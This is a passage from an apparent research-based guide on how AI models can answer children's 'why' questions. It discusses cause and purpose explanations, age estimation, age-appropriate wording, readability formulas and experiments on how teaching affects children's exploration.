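Loewenstein's 1994 *information-gap* account of curiosity offers one explanation for these results. In this account, people who notice that they lack a piece of information feel deprived, and curiosity is the wish to end that feeling. According to Mills and colleagues, a person can end the feeling by learning more or by giving up because the gap looks too large to close. Chouinard's *Children's questions* (2007) adds that preschoolers who ask about such a gap are particularly receptive to the answer.

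The account makes different predictions for full, partial and empty answers. The child who asked how snakes can hear without ears might have received any of these answers.

| Reply | What the child still lacks | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full: "Snakes do have ears, but they're inside the head. Sounds make the snake's jaw and skull shake a tiny bit, and the shaking reaches the ears." | Nothing the question asked for | The child is satisfied, or asks about something new in the answer |
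| Partial: "They have ears inside their heads." | How sound gets in | The child asks a follow-up question, if they notice what is missing |
| Empty: "Snakes have their own special way of hearing." | The whole answer | The child asks again or gives up, or does nothing if the reply passes for an answer |

The results for empty answers fit well with the idea that children seek explanations when they notice a gap in what they know. Preschoolers repeated their questions after non-explanations, and older children asked the app for more after circular ones. Six-year-olds often accepted circular explanations, which also fits if they didn't notice that anything was missing.

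The account has more trouble explaining what happens after full answers. If curiosity ended when a gap closed, an explanation should have ended the conversation, yet the six children in Frazier and colleagues' transcripts asked far more follow-up questions after explanations. Supporters could reply that answers reveal new gaps. For example, a child has to know that a snake's ears are inside its head before wondering how sound gets in. This is plausible, but if an answer can either end curiosity or renew it, the account predicts little until someone can say in advance which answers will end it and which will renew it.

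There is little evidence for deliberately leaving something out of an answer so that the child asks for it. Dashiell's *How to Motivate a Curious Preschooler* reports research suggesting that preschoolers are most interested when they have enough information to make them curious but not so much that the subject becomes boring. Frazier told Live Science that preliminary results from another study pointed to an ideal amount of detail. These findings are a reason to keep an explanation short, but they do not show that children benefit when someone withholds part of an answer they asked for.

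Any explanation a child can follow will leave something unexplained. Telling a seven-year-old that air bounces blue light around more than red explains why the sky is blue, but not why air affects the two colours differently. That is a good place to stop, because the child has an answer to their question and can ask the next one if they want to. Stopping there also leaves them something to find out, which matters because, as Liquin and Lombrozo note, direct teaching can reduce how much preschoolers explore beyond what they are taught.

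### When "why" could mean two things

A true and informative reply can still answer a different question from the one the child meant. "Why do pangolins have scales?" might mean "How did they come to have scales?" or "What are the scales for?" An answer about causes is *mechanistic* if it describes how something works, and an answer about purposes is *teleological*. Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) found that most of the questions children asked in their study could have been requests for either kind of answer.

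| Question | Cause | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Why do pangolins have scales? | Their skin grows them from the same material as our fingernails | The scales protect them from animals that bite |
| Why does a kettle whistle? | Steam rushes out through a small hole | The whistle tells people that the water is boiling |
| Why are some rocks pointy? | Water freezes in cracks and breaks pieces off | None |

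A kettle's whistle has a purpose in the ordinary sense because people designed it. Nobody designed the pangolin's scales, but protection still helps explain why pangolins have them, since ancestors with better scales were more likely to survive and have young. A rock's shape has a cause but no purpose, though young children often think it has one. *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations* (Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise, 2018) gives the example of children accepting that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them, an explanation most Western-educated adults would reject.

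When a child's question could be about either a cause or a purpose, an assistant can usually give both in a sentence each. This is quicker than asking which one the child meant, and a five-year-old may not be able to say. The assistant can use the rest of the conversation to decide which to give first. A child who says "What are they for?" is asking for a purpose, while one who has just been looking at a kettle's spout probably wants to know what makes the noise.

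When a child asks about rocks, weather or the colour of the sky, the assistant should give the cause. If the child has suggested a purpose, it should also say that there isn't one: "Animals do scratch on pointy rocks, but the rocks didn't get pointy to help them." Otherwise, the child could believe both the cause and the mistaken purpose.

When a purpose comes to mind first, as it often does with animals, the cause is easy to leave out. The Hechinger Report's *How you talk to your child might make them smarter* describes a working paper by Kurkul and colleagues in which young children who heard more mechanistic explanations learned more. One working paper is limited support, but adding a sentence about how the thing works takes little effort.

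### A weak reply and a good one

"Why do cats purr?" can also ask for a cause or a purpose. This reply provides neither:

> "Cats purr because they have a purring instinct. It's a special sound they make, and it's part of what makes them such wonderful pets!"

- **"What a great question!"** is kind, but the child has to get through it before reaching the answer.
- **"Because they have a natural purring instinct"** is circular. "Instinct" may be a new word to the child, but here it means only that cats purr because they tend to purr. A six-year-old could easily take this for an explanation.
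- **"It's a special sound that cats make"** repeats what the child knew when they asked.
- **"Such wonderful pets"** changes the subject in a friendly way, much like the remark about milk on cereal.

A better reply is about as easy to read and contains an explanation:

> "When a cat purrs, little folds in its throat shake very fast as it breathes in and out. That makes the rumbling sound. Cats often purr when they feel cosy, and kittens purr while they drink their mother's milk, which may let her know they're all right. Cats sometimes purr when they're hurt, too, and scientists aren't sure why."

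- **The folds in the throat** are the cause. The child can put a hand on their own throat and hum to feel something similar.
- **The kittens** are there in case the child meant "What is purring for?" The word "may" is honest about how much anyone knows.
- **The hurt cat** corrects a common belief that purring always means a cat is happy. It also leaves a real puzzle, but only after the reply has answered the question.
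- **The length** suits a child who can follow four sentences. For a younger child, the assistant could stop after "cosy" and let the child ask for more.

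## Fitting the reply to the child's age

The four-sentence answer about why cats purr is too long for most four-year-olds and may be too short for a twelve-year-old. An assistant can fit an explanation to a child in three steps.

1. Estimate the child's age from the settings and the conversation.
2. Choose the length, the vocabulary and the number of causal steps, meaning how many links there are in the chain from cause to effect.
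3. Check the draft for words and ideas the child is unlikely to know, and for mistakes that crept in during simplification.

### Estimating the age

The best evidence of a child's age is usually a setting that the child, a parent or a teacher has filled in. The chatbot in *Ask Me Anything* offered three age ranges, 7–9, 9–11 and 12–14, and added the chosen one to the language model's instructions. Settings can mislead when siblings share a tablet, so a child's statement "I'm six" should count for more than a profile that gives the age as ten.

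Without a setting, the assistant has to rely on the conversation, and school words alone are a poor guide to the speaker's age. "My daughter's Year 2 teacher asked her why leaves change colour" mentions a young child, but a parent wrote it. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates whether a speaker is under 18. The system first identifies whom each cue describes. It treats a current school task, or an adult responsibility such as a job, as strong evidence of age. Emotional language and family conflict count only when several such cues agree and no stronger cue contradicts them.

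The researchers tested the system on 1,665 computer-generated Chinese dialogues, half of them with speakers under 18, in which nobody stated an age or school stage. The system flagged 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. Fifty adult readers averaged 72.6% accuracy on 40 of the dialogues, most of which were chosen to be difficult.

The system would be less precise in a product used mainly by adults. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults in the test. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, it would flag about 90 of them and about 56 of the 900 adults, so more than a third of the people it flagged would be adults. An under-18 flag also doesn't show whether to write for a four-year-old or a seventeen-year-old.

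Spelling and typing are unreliable cues too. First graders who tried the *Ask Me Anything* chatbot often had trouble typing, so adults helped them. A six-year-old's question can therefore arrive perfectly spelled. Voice products that transcribe speech before passing it to a model also discard the sound of the child's voice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using about 30 seconds of speech from each of 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o each placed the speaker above 13 more than half the time when given transcripts, but 12% and 3% of the time, respectively, when given the recordings.

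Gemini's average estimate from the transcripts was 11 years. It rose to 16 when the researchers cut the transcripts to about six seconds of speech, roughly the length of a single question. Newer models may do better, and companies that build age prediction into their products can also use account history. But one typed question contains so little information about age that an assistant should treat its first estimate as a rough guess and revise it as the child says more.

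### One explanation at three ages

Suppose a child asks, "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" A four-year-old could hear this:

> "Leaves have yellow hiding inside them all summer. In autumn the green goes away. Then you can see the yellow!"

An eight-year-old could manage more:

> "Leaves are green because they're full of chlorophyll. That's the green stuff a tree uses to make food from sunlight. In autumn there's less sunlight, so the tree stops making chlorophyll and the green fades. The yellow was there all summer, but the green was hiding it."

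A twelve-year-old could follow a longer explanation with an exception:

> "Leaves are green because of chlorophyll, which captures sunlight so that the tree can make sugar. Chlorophyll breaks down all the time, so the tree keeps replacing it. When the days get shorter and colder, the tree stops replacing it and takes back nitrogen and other useful substances before the leaf falls. Once the green has gone, you can see yellow and orange pigments that were there all summer. Some trees also make a red pigment in autumn."

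The three versions are 20, 47 and 86 words long. The first has one causal step, which is that the yellow shows because the green goes away. The second has three: less sunlight makes the tree stop producing chlorophyll, which makes the green fade, which reveals the yellow. The third also explains why the green fades when production stops and what the tree gains by stopping.

The eight-year-old's version introduces the word "chlorophyll" and follows it with a plain description, since a child that age can learn a new word if it is explained. "Pigments" and "nitrogen" first appear in the twelve-year-old's version. The four-year-old's version leaves out why the green goes away, and a child who wonders can ask.

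All three versions are true, so the child won't have to unlearn the first one later. An assistant could tell a four-year-old that trees get sleepy and paint their leaves, which is easier to picture but false.

Age is only a stand-in for what a child knows. A six-year-old who asks where the chlorophyll goes has shown that an answer meant for an eight-year-old would be too simple, regardless of the age in the child's profile.

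### Telling a model that it is talking to a child

Language models do not simplify this much unless something indicates that a child is asking. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) measured the difference in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, which introduced KIDBench in May 2026. KIDBench contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, in ten categories. The researchers put each one to 13 models in three ways:

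- **No cue:** the question alone, such as "Why is the sky blue?"
- **Implied child:** the same question with a detail that suggests a child, such as looking up at the sky from the back seat on the way to school.
- **Stated age:** the question alone, with an instruction telling the model that it is responding to a child aged 7 to 11.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on safety, developmental fit, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. Implying a child raised the average score by 0.887 points over no cue, and stating the age raised it by 1.667. These are averages over the 13 models:

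| | No cue | Implied child | Stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, all five criteria | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| All questions, developmental fit only | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Harmless curiosity questions, all five criteria | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Most of the categories cover sensitive subjects such as self-harm, bullying and online privacy, where a reply written for an adult can be very unsuitable for a child. Stating the child's age raised scores less on ordinary curiosity questions, by about 1.1 points, but this brought most models close to the top of the scale. Developers can state the age in a single sentence of instructions.

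The judge marked 88% of the no-cue replies as a developmental mismatch, meaning that they did not suit a child of 7 to 11. The models had no reason to think a child was asking, and many of the same replies might have satisfied an adult, so this is not an error rate in the usual sense. It does suggest that children will often get unsuitable replies from an assistant that assumes everyone is an adult.

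The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. Arif and colleagues used a single model for the benchmark scores and did not calibrate it against human experts' scores, and no children read the replies. The judge gave lower scores on average than six other models that rated the same 100 replies, so a different judge might well have marked fewer than 88% as mismatched. The differences between the three conditions are more convincing because the same judge scored them all. However, a judge that favors short words and a warm tone would score replies with those features higher even if a child did not understand the explanation.

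Factual errors rose from 3.4% of replies to 7.6% when the question implied that a child was asking. Developers who add a child's age to the instructions should therefore check accuracy as well as style.

### Asking for a particular level

Ages seven to eleven are a wide range, and a developer may want a reply suited to one end of it. In *ELI-WHY*, an early test of whether models can write for a given level, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 "why" questions. They asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to explain 400 of them for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Adult raters then guessed the intended level of each explanation. Their majority choice was correct about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Raters placed most of the explanations at high-school level.

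For 40 questions, the researchers also searched the web for explanations suited to each level, and the raters matched 79% of these to the intended level. This shows that adults can recognise the levels when the explanations really differ, although the two percentages come from different sets of questions. All the raters were adults, including those standing in for people with an elementary education, so the study did not test what a child would understand. The model it tested is also now more than three years old.

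Later studies found that the youngest readers were still the hardest to write for. *EDUADAPT* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) describes a dataset of nearly 48,000 science questions and answers for grades 1 to 12. The researchers told nine open models which grade to write for, and three model judges scored the answers to the open-ended questions out of 10. The highest average score was 6.22 for grades 1 and 2 (about ages six to eight) and 8.38 for grades 9 to 12.

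Part of that gap may come from the test. Models generated its questions and reference answers, and human reviewers rated the material for the youngest grades lowest. But Naeem and colleagues read a sample of 60 replies and found that answers for young children often combined suitably simple language with invented facts. A parent skimming such a friendly-sounding answer might not notice that it is wrong.

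Extra training can bring a model's wording closer to the intended grade level. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "Answer for 3rd graders" produced replies above that level. The researchers trained six versions of a model on answers for different levels, from grades 1 and 2 up to adults. This raised the share of replies at the intended level by an average of 35.64 percentage points over prompting. Adults also ranked the six versions in roughly the intended order of difficulty.

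However, Oh and colleagues used readability formulas both to sort the training answers and to measure success, so the gain mainly shows that the models learned to satisfy the formulas. The researchers acknowledge that simple wording doesn't make a hard idea simple. Replacing "atmosphere" with "air" helps a child who doesn't know the longer word, but a child with no experience of workplaces will struggle with "organizational culture" however it is worded.

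Even vocabulary is hard to control through instructions alone. *Right at My Level* (2026) tested models that were told to rewrite texts using only words within a set level for language learners. At the easiest level of English, the rewritten texts averaged 42.6% on a measure of how much of the vocabulary was within the level, up from 20.2% for the originals. Language learners differ from young children, but a developer who writes "use only words a six-year-old knows" should expect the model to use some harder words anyway.

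### What readability formulas measure

Developers often check drafts with a readability formula because it takes no time and needs no human reader. The *Flesch-Kincaid grade level* estimates the American school grade at which a pupil could read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The eight-year-old's explanation of autumn leaves has 47 words, 4 sentences and 60 syllables:

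0.39 × (47 ÷ 4) + 11.8 × (60 ÷ 47) − 15.59 ≈ 4.1

That score corresponds to fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, so it is slightly high for an eight-year-old. The twelve-year-old's version scores 6.6, which is about right. The four-year-old's version was written for a child who cannot read, but it scores 2.9 because "yellow", "summer" and "hiding" have two syllables. A four-year-old would understand all three words when hearing them.

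The formula uses only sentence length and syllable counts. All three scores would stay the same if the words within each sentence were shuffled, or if "yellow" were replaced with "purple", which would make the explanations false. The circular answer "Leaves change colour in autumn because that is what leaves do" scores 3.7, so it looks more suitable for a young child than the real explanation that scores 4.1.

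Readability formulas are also a doubtful guide to how easily people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports that widely used readability scores predicted reading ease poorly, and that simple measures such as word length, word frequency and how unexpected a word is in context did better.

Listing the abilities a child needs to understand a text is one way to judge its difficulty more fully. In *CLARA*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o do this for children's stories by choosing from 122 labelled abilities, such as following cause and effect or seeing another person's point of view. Each ability belongs to one or more age groups, and the group with the most matches is the estimated age group for the story. On 1,030 stories, these estimates agreed with publishers' age ranges 90% of the time, compared with 73% when GPT-4o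 judged the age directly and 60% for Flesch-Kincaid.

Publishers' age ranges are often broad and partly a matter of convention, and explanations differ from stories. Still, the method suggests a better check than asking "Is this suitable for an eight-year-old?" An assistant could list the words and facts that each causal step in its draft depends on, then explain or remove any the child probably doesn't know. For example, the second version of the leaves explanation requires the child to accept that trees make food, which many eight-year-olds have heard at school and most four-year-olds have not.

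The draft also has to keep its meaning. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes earlier research in which models told to write at a given reading level often missed it and changed what the text said. The paper's method measures each draft and separately checks that the content is still there, because deleting the difficult parts is an easy way to improve a score. An assistant that revised the leaf explanation until it scored below grade 2 might well drop the part about sunlight, which is the cause the child asked for.

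### When the age is unknown

If an assistant mistakes an adult for a child and gives the eight-year-old's explanation of leaves, the adult gets a correct answer and may feel talked down to, but can easily ask for more detail. A child mistaken for an adult may understand none of the explanation and say nothing, not knowing how to ask for a simpler one. In *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform* (2026), children in classrooms enjoyed asking a model about the Earth and space but sometimes found it hard to understand, and the system could not recognise when they hesitated.

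For a curiosity question, treating a child as an adult is usually a worse error than treating an adult as a child. When nothing suggests an age, the assistant should begin with an explanation that an eight-year-old could follow, without baby talk or remarks about the reader being a child. It can then add a sentence of detail for an older reader. Someone who asks about "carotenoid retention during leaf senescence" doesn't need the simple version.

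How a product treats missing evidence can matter more than how well it estimates age. On six-second recordings of children, GPT-4o often refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 or failed to return an answer. Stewart and colleagues calculated that a product would mistake these children for over-13s 15% of the time if it treated every non-answer as a child, and 80% of the time if it treated every non-answer as an adult. Because every speaker was a child, the study couldn't measure the first policy's drawback, which is that it would treat some adults as children.

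Adults mistaken for children lose little if the assistant only simplifies its wording, but much more if it also changes what it will tell them. A parent who asks how much medicine to give a feverish toddler needs the dose, and "ask a grown-up" would be useless or even dangerous. A weak guess that the user is a child therefore justifies plain wording, but it is a poor reason to withhold information that an adult may urgently need.

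Asking "How old are you?" before answering would delay the explanation and collect personal information that the assistant rarely needs. The assistant should explain the leaves first and then offer, "I can make that simpler or tell you more." Both children and adults can accept that offer without giving their age.

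## Keeping the child exploring after the answer

How the assistant ends its answer may affect what a child does next. After hearing why leaves change colour, for example, the child might go outside to look at some, ask another question or decide there is nothing more to find out. Most of the evidence comes from preschoolers playing with toys. It covers both curiosity and learning, and an ending that helps with one may not help with the other. Curiosity shows in what children do next, such as how many things they try or what they ask, while learning shows in what they can remember or explain afterwards.

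### When teaching stops children looking

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Each child saw a toy made of coloured plastic pipes, which had four functions that were hard to spot. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden inside one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a yellow pad played musical notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

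The experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways:

- Teaching (25 children): she said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," made it squeak, said, "This is how my toy works!" and did it again.
- Interrupted teaching (20 children): she did the same, then broke off because she had forgotten to write something down.
- Accident (20 children): she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by mistake, acted surprised and repeated it.
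- No demonstration (20 children): she only looked at the toy with the child.

She then invited every child to play and work out what the toy did, and left them to it.

| | Teaching | Interrupted teaching | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 seconds | 180 seconds | 133 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
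| Share of playtime spent on the squeak | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The children in the teaching group clearly learned what they were shown, since they spent two thirds of their time making the toy squeak. But on average they found about half a function fewer than the other children. They had also tried fewer kinds of action by the end of the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain why they found fewer. The evidence that teaching shortened playing time is weaker. Children who saw the accident stopped almost as soon as those in the teaching group, and in a second experiment playing time did not differ reliably between groups.

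### What a child infers from a helpful teacher

Bonawitz and colleagues think the children were reasoning sensibly. A helpful teacher who knows a toy well will show everything it does. If she shows only a squeak, then squeaking is probably all there is. The researchers express this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief when new evidence comes in:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the toy, such as "it has a second function", and *d* is the demonstration. P(h) is how probable the child thought the hypothesis was before the demonstration. P(d | h) is how probable the demonstration would be if the hypothesis were true, and it depends on who chose the demonstration and why. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the hypotheses must still be scaled to add up to 1.

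Some invented numbers show how much the teacher matters. Suppose a child starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the toy has a second function, and a 0.9 chance that the teacher would have shown it if it existed. The chance of seeing only a squeak is then 0.1 if there is a second function and 1 if there isn't. After the demonstration, the probability of a second function is:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.04

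The child first thought a second function quite possible and now almost rules it out. An experimenter who squeaks the toy by accident would be just as likely to do so whether or not it had other functions, so her demonstration gives no evidence about them, and the probability of a second function stays at 0.3.

An interruption makes the teacher's silence less informative, because she might have been about to show more. If the interruption halves the chance that she would already have shown a second function, from 0.9 to 0.45, the probability that one exists falls only to about 0.19.

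The experiment tested the direction of these effects, not their exact size, and other explanations could produce the same pattern. For example, a child might hear "This is how my toy works!" as an instruction about what to do with it. The second experiment, in which 64 children saw the toy squeak in one of four situations, makes this explanation less likely. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 of the toy's other functions, and those who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found 0.75. Those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31, and those who heard her say she liked making the toy squeak found 1.00.

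Children who overheard another child's lesson also explored less. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect other children to know about as much as they do, so a lesson for one child applies to the others, whereas a teacher might choose something different to show an adult. Children who saw their parent being taught learned to make the toy squeak equally well, so inattention probably doesn't explain why they explored more. If the same reasoning applies to speech, a voice assistant's answer to one child could also discourage a listening brother or sister from exploring the subject.

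### Whether spoken answers have the same effect

The interrupted lesson matters most to an assistant's developers. Children in that condition heard the same introduction and saw the same squeak as the teaching group. The only difference in their lesson was that they had reason to think the teacher hadn't finished, and they explored much more widely. An assistant that answers the question and then makes clear that there is more to find out might preserve a child's exploration in the same way. This is an inference from experiments with toys, and neither tested spoken answers.

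The effect could well be weaker when the assistant is answering a child's question. The children at the museum hadn't asked how the toy worked, so the teacher decided what the lesson would cover. A child who asks why the sky is blue has set the topic and expects an answer only to that question. That child might think there was only a 0.2 chance that the assistant would mention sunsets, even if they were interesting. If the child started with the same 0.3 probability that sunsets were interesting, hearing nothing about them would lower it only to about 0.26. Frazier and colleagues also recorded children asking follow-up questions after explanations, which suggests that an answer often leaves a child's interest intact.

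But the inference is stronger when the teacher seems to know everything, and some children think AI does, as one child in the Uppsala experiment said. Such a child has more reason than most to assume that there is nothing to find beyond what an assistant mentions.

Unlike an explanation of the sky, a toy also gives the child something to pull or press right away. After an explanation, telling the child that there is more to discover will help only if the child can look, try something or ask.

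Bonawitz and colleagues designed the toy to do more than the experimenter showed. A teacher with enough time would have demonstrated all four functions, leaving little to discover. The researchers think the right balance between teaching and exploration depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely children are to find things out by themselves. A child is very unlikely to discover alone that air scatters blue light, so an assistant gains little by withholding that explanation.

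### Later experiments on demonstrations

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 preschoolers in Hungary with a new toy. They repeated the teaching, interrupted and no-demonstration conditions and added conditions in which children made the discovery themselves. In the new conditions, the experimenter let each child play until the child found one of the toy's four functions, then took the toy back. She told some of these children, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and said only "Super" to others. All the children then played alone.

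Telling children that a function was how to play with the toy drew them back to that function, whether they or the experimenter had found it. It limited their exploration only when the experimenter had demonstrated the function. Confirming a child's own discovery therefore seems less likely to stop them exploring than giving a demonstration. If a child works out from a clue why the moon seems to follow the car, the assistant can probably say "Yes, that's it" without discouraging further exploration.

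The comparison has a weakness, though. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the discovery conditions who were unwilling or unable to find a function, while the two demonstration conditions lost only five children to passivity. The children who remained in the discovery conditions may have been keener explorers to begin with.

A teacher's choice of words can matter too. *Flexible Minds in Context* (Sebree, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, reports an experiment with 220 children, nearly all aged three to seven. Each child watched a video of an adult who said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works." The child then saw pictures of the adult switching on a light, either by pressing it or by waving a finger in the air above it. Children tried more kinds of action after seeing the unexpected wave, and the "I wonder" wording increased the variety further.

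When an assistant knows the answer, it can't honestly copy that wording and say, for example, "I wonder why the sky is blue." But it can point out what is surprising in a true explanation, such as that the yellow was in the leaf all summer. It can also say when scientists don't know something.

The Bayesian account also predicts that learners will apply a new word to a narrower range of things when a knowledgeable teacher picks the example than when someone less knowledgeable does. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank ran five experiments to check an earlier demonstration of this. Taken together, the experiments showed the same effect, but it was smaller than in the original study. The reduction in exploration after teaching might likewise prove smaller than the museum results suggest.

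### Asking about the toy instead of demonstrating it

A teacher can draw a child's attention to something without showing what it does. Yu, Landrum and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning Supports Effective Transmission of Knowledge and Increased Exploratory Learning*, compared this with direct instruction in 180 children aged four to six. An adult who knew all about a toy either told the child to push a button or asked what would happen if the child pushed it. Both approaches taught children what the button did, but those who heard the question played longer and found more of the toy's other functions.

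Children also benefited when they overheard the adult ask someone else the question, but not when the person asking didn't know how the toy worked. This fits the Bayesian account. A knowledgeable teacher who only asks about a button hasn't tried to show everything the toy does, so her silence about the rest is little evidence that there is nothing more to find.

These children could answer the question with almost no effort by pressing a button, so developers can't infer from the result what happens when a child has no way to find out.

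In *Pedagogical Questions Empower Exploration* (2019), Jean, Daubert and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving 100 children aged four to six a machine they could not get to work. The children first saw it play music when the experimenter put a block on top. She then said that something about the machine had changed, and secretly left it switched off. She asked some children, "What happens if you change these sliders?" and told others to change the sliders and see. The rest overheard the question, either from the experimenter or from an adult who didn't know how the machine worked.

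Children could then play for up to five minutes. Those who were asked the question directly changed something and tested the block 11.0 times on average, compared with 7.1 times for those given the instruction. Children who overheard the question averaged 6.0 times when the experimenter asked it and 3.9 when the other adult did. The researchers had also expected the question to make children play longer before seeking help, but the difference in playing time was not statistically significant. Children also did not try a greater variety of things after the question than after the instruction.

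The question thus led to more attempts of much the same kind. This persistence is useful when the child can find the solution, but it may only lead to more failures before someone explains if the machine cannot work or the answer to a "why" question depends on unfamiliar physics.

*Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* (Daubert, Yu and colleagues, 2020) measured how well children understood an explanation, which neither of the experiments above did. The 72 children were aged about three and a half to four and a half, and the explanation was about how feelings can affect the body, for instance how worrying can cause a tummy ache. Many children of that age do not accept this. An experimenter read each child three storybooks, twice each, over two weeks. One set of books explained the idea in statements such as "When you feel happy, you might also smile." Another turned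 some of these statements into questions, such as "When you feel happy, might you smile?" A control set told the same stories without the idea.

Afterwards, the children heard about a new character with a tummy ache, and they said what they thought had caused it. Of the 24 children in each group, nine who had heard the books with questions blamed worry, compared with three who had heard the books with statements only and two who had heard the control books. Children who had heard the questions also remembered more details of the stories. But they were no more willing than the others to accept that different feelings could have other physical effects.

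With groups this small, a difference at least as large as nine against three would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers' main statistical test on this point compared the books containing questions with the control books, which provides little evidence about whether questions work better than statements. The memory finding is better evidence because its test compared the question group with both other groups.

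The experimenter asked her questions without waiting for a reply, and the books still contained plenty of direct explanation. An assistant could do the same within a direct answer: "What happens when sunlight bumps into the air? The blue part bounces around the most." A child can think about the question or just keep listening, and either way gets the explanation in the same message. However, Daubert and colleagues measured learning and memory, so their experiment isn't evidence that such questions make a child more curious afterwards.

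One attempt to extend this research found no benefit. In *Effects of Pedagogical Questioning on Singaporean Young Children's Learning of Novel Categories*, Chwee asked 30 children aged five to seven to work out how two kinds of cartoon robot differed. The answer was that one kind had pointy feet and the other had flat feet. A teacher told some children this and asked others which robot was more likely to fall over. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they sorted new robots, how long they explored the cards or how many other differences they noticed.

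Chwee suggests that children in Singapore may be less used to adults who teach by asking questions. That is possible, but pandemic restrictions left seven or eight children in each group instead of the planned 20, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the experiment can't show that the questions failed. Still, the favourable results come from American children playing with machines or listening to stories, and may not hold elsewhere.

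### Parents who explain and parents who ask

In museums, researchers can watch children explore exhibits while their parents talk as they normally would. In *Understanding Parents' Roles in Children's Learning and Engagement*, Joy, Law and colleagues (2021) recorded 31 families, with 63 children in total, at a zoo, an aquarium and a children's museum, and noted what each person did in every 30-second interval.

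When parents explained more, their children spent more time looking at the exhibit but gave fewer explanations of their own. Parents' explanations were not reliably linked to how often children asked for scientific information. Children's questions are the study's closest measure of curiosity, so the lack of a link is mildly reassuring for an assistant that explains things.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the children asked few questions and gave even fewer explanations, about one for every five children when no museum educator was present. It is also unclear who was influencing whom. A parent may start explaining because a child has gone quiet, or say nothing because the child is already talking. At the aquarium, one parent listened while a child pointed out that a Komodo dragon was breathing and shedding its skin.

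Joy and colleagues also describe earlier museum research. Callanan and colleagues found that children talked more about the science when their parents asked them for explanations and less when their parents supplied them. In an experiment, Chandler-Campbell and colleagues told some parents to ask scientific questions and others to make scientific statements, and children responded more to the questions. But a question, unlike a statement, calls for a reply, so a child who says more after "Why do you think it has claws?" may just be answering politely.

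Parents sometimes don't know the answer either. When a child at a flight simulator asked what knots were, the parent guessed that they measured speed, "or distance". Turning the question back on the child can be a good way for an unsure parent to start finding out with them. An assistant doesn't need to do this when it can correctly answer that knots measure speed.

A short remark before children start exploring can affect what they learn. In *Components and Mechanisms*, Attisano, Nancekivell and Denison (2021) studied 61 children aged four to eight at a living-history museum in Canada, using a coffee grinder from about 1914. Before going in, half of the children heard that the parts inside the machine made it work the way it did. The others heard that it had worked that way for a long time. Each child explored the grinder with a parent for up to five minutes, then explained it to a puppet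 that was supposed to know nothing about it.

The remark about the parts didn't significantly change how many children talked about the mechanism while exploring. But adults who read what the children told Mr. Mouse rated the children who had heard the remark as more knowledgeable. Those children were also about six months older on average, which may account for some of the difference, since older children remembered more about the grinder.

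How children explore also depends on what adults encourage them to do. Attisano and colleagues describe another study, in which parents at a gear exhibit received cards with suggestions. Children whose parents were asked to encourage explanations spent more time testing how the gears worked, while those whose parents were asked to encourage exploration spent more time building complicated machines. A developer therefore has to decide whether an invitation at the end of an answer should help the child understand that answer better or discover something new.

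### Agents designed to encourage curiosity

Researchers have also built robots and chatbots for this purpose. In *Can Children Catch Curiosity from a Social Robot?* (2015), Gordon, Breazeal and Engel had children play an educational tablet game with a robot that behaved like a younger child. The robot acted curious with only some of the children, and they scored higher than the rest on some measures of curiosity but not all. A robot's example may therefore encourage certain kinds of curious behaviour without making a child more curious in general.

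Abdelghani, Oudeyer and colleagues took a different approach in *Conversational agents for fostering curiosity-driven learning in children* (2022) by training children to ask questions themselves. Fifty-one primary-school pupils worked with either an agent that gave them cues for thinking of questions or a neutral one. Pupils who received cues asked more and better questions, explored for longer and learned more. The study is unusual in showing gains in both curiosity and learning. However, an agent that helps children form their own questions is quite different from a chatbot that answers a child's question and then asks one of its own.

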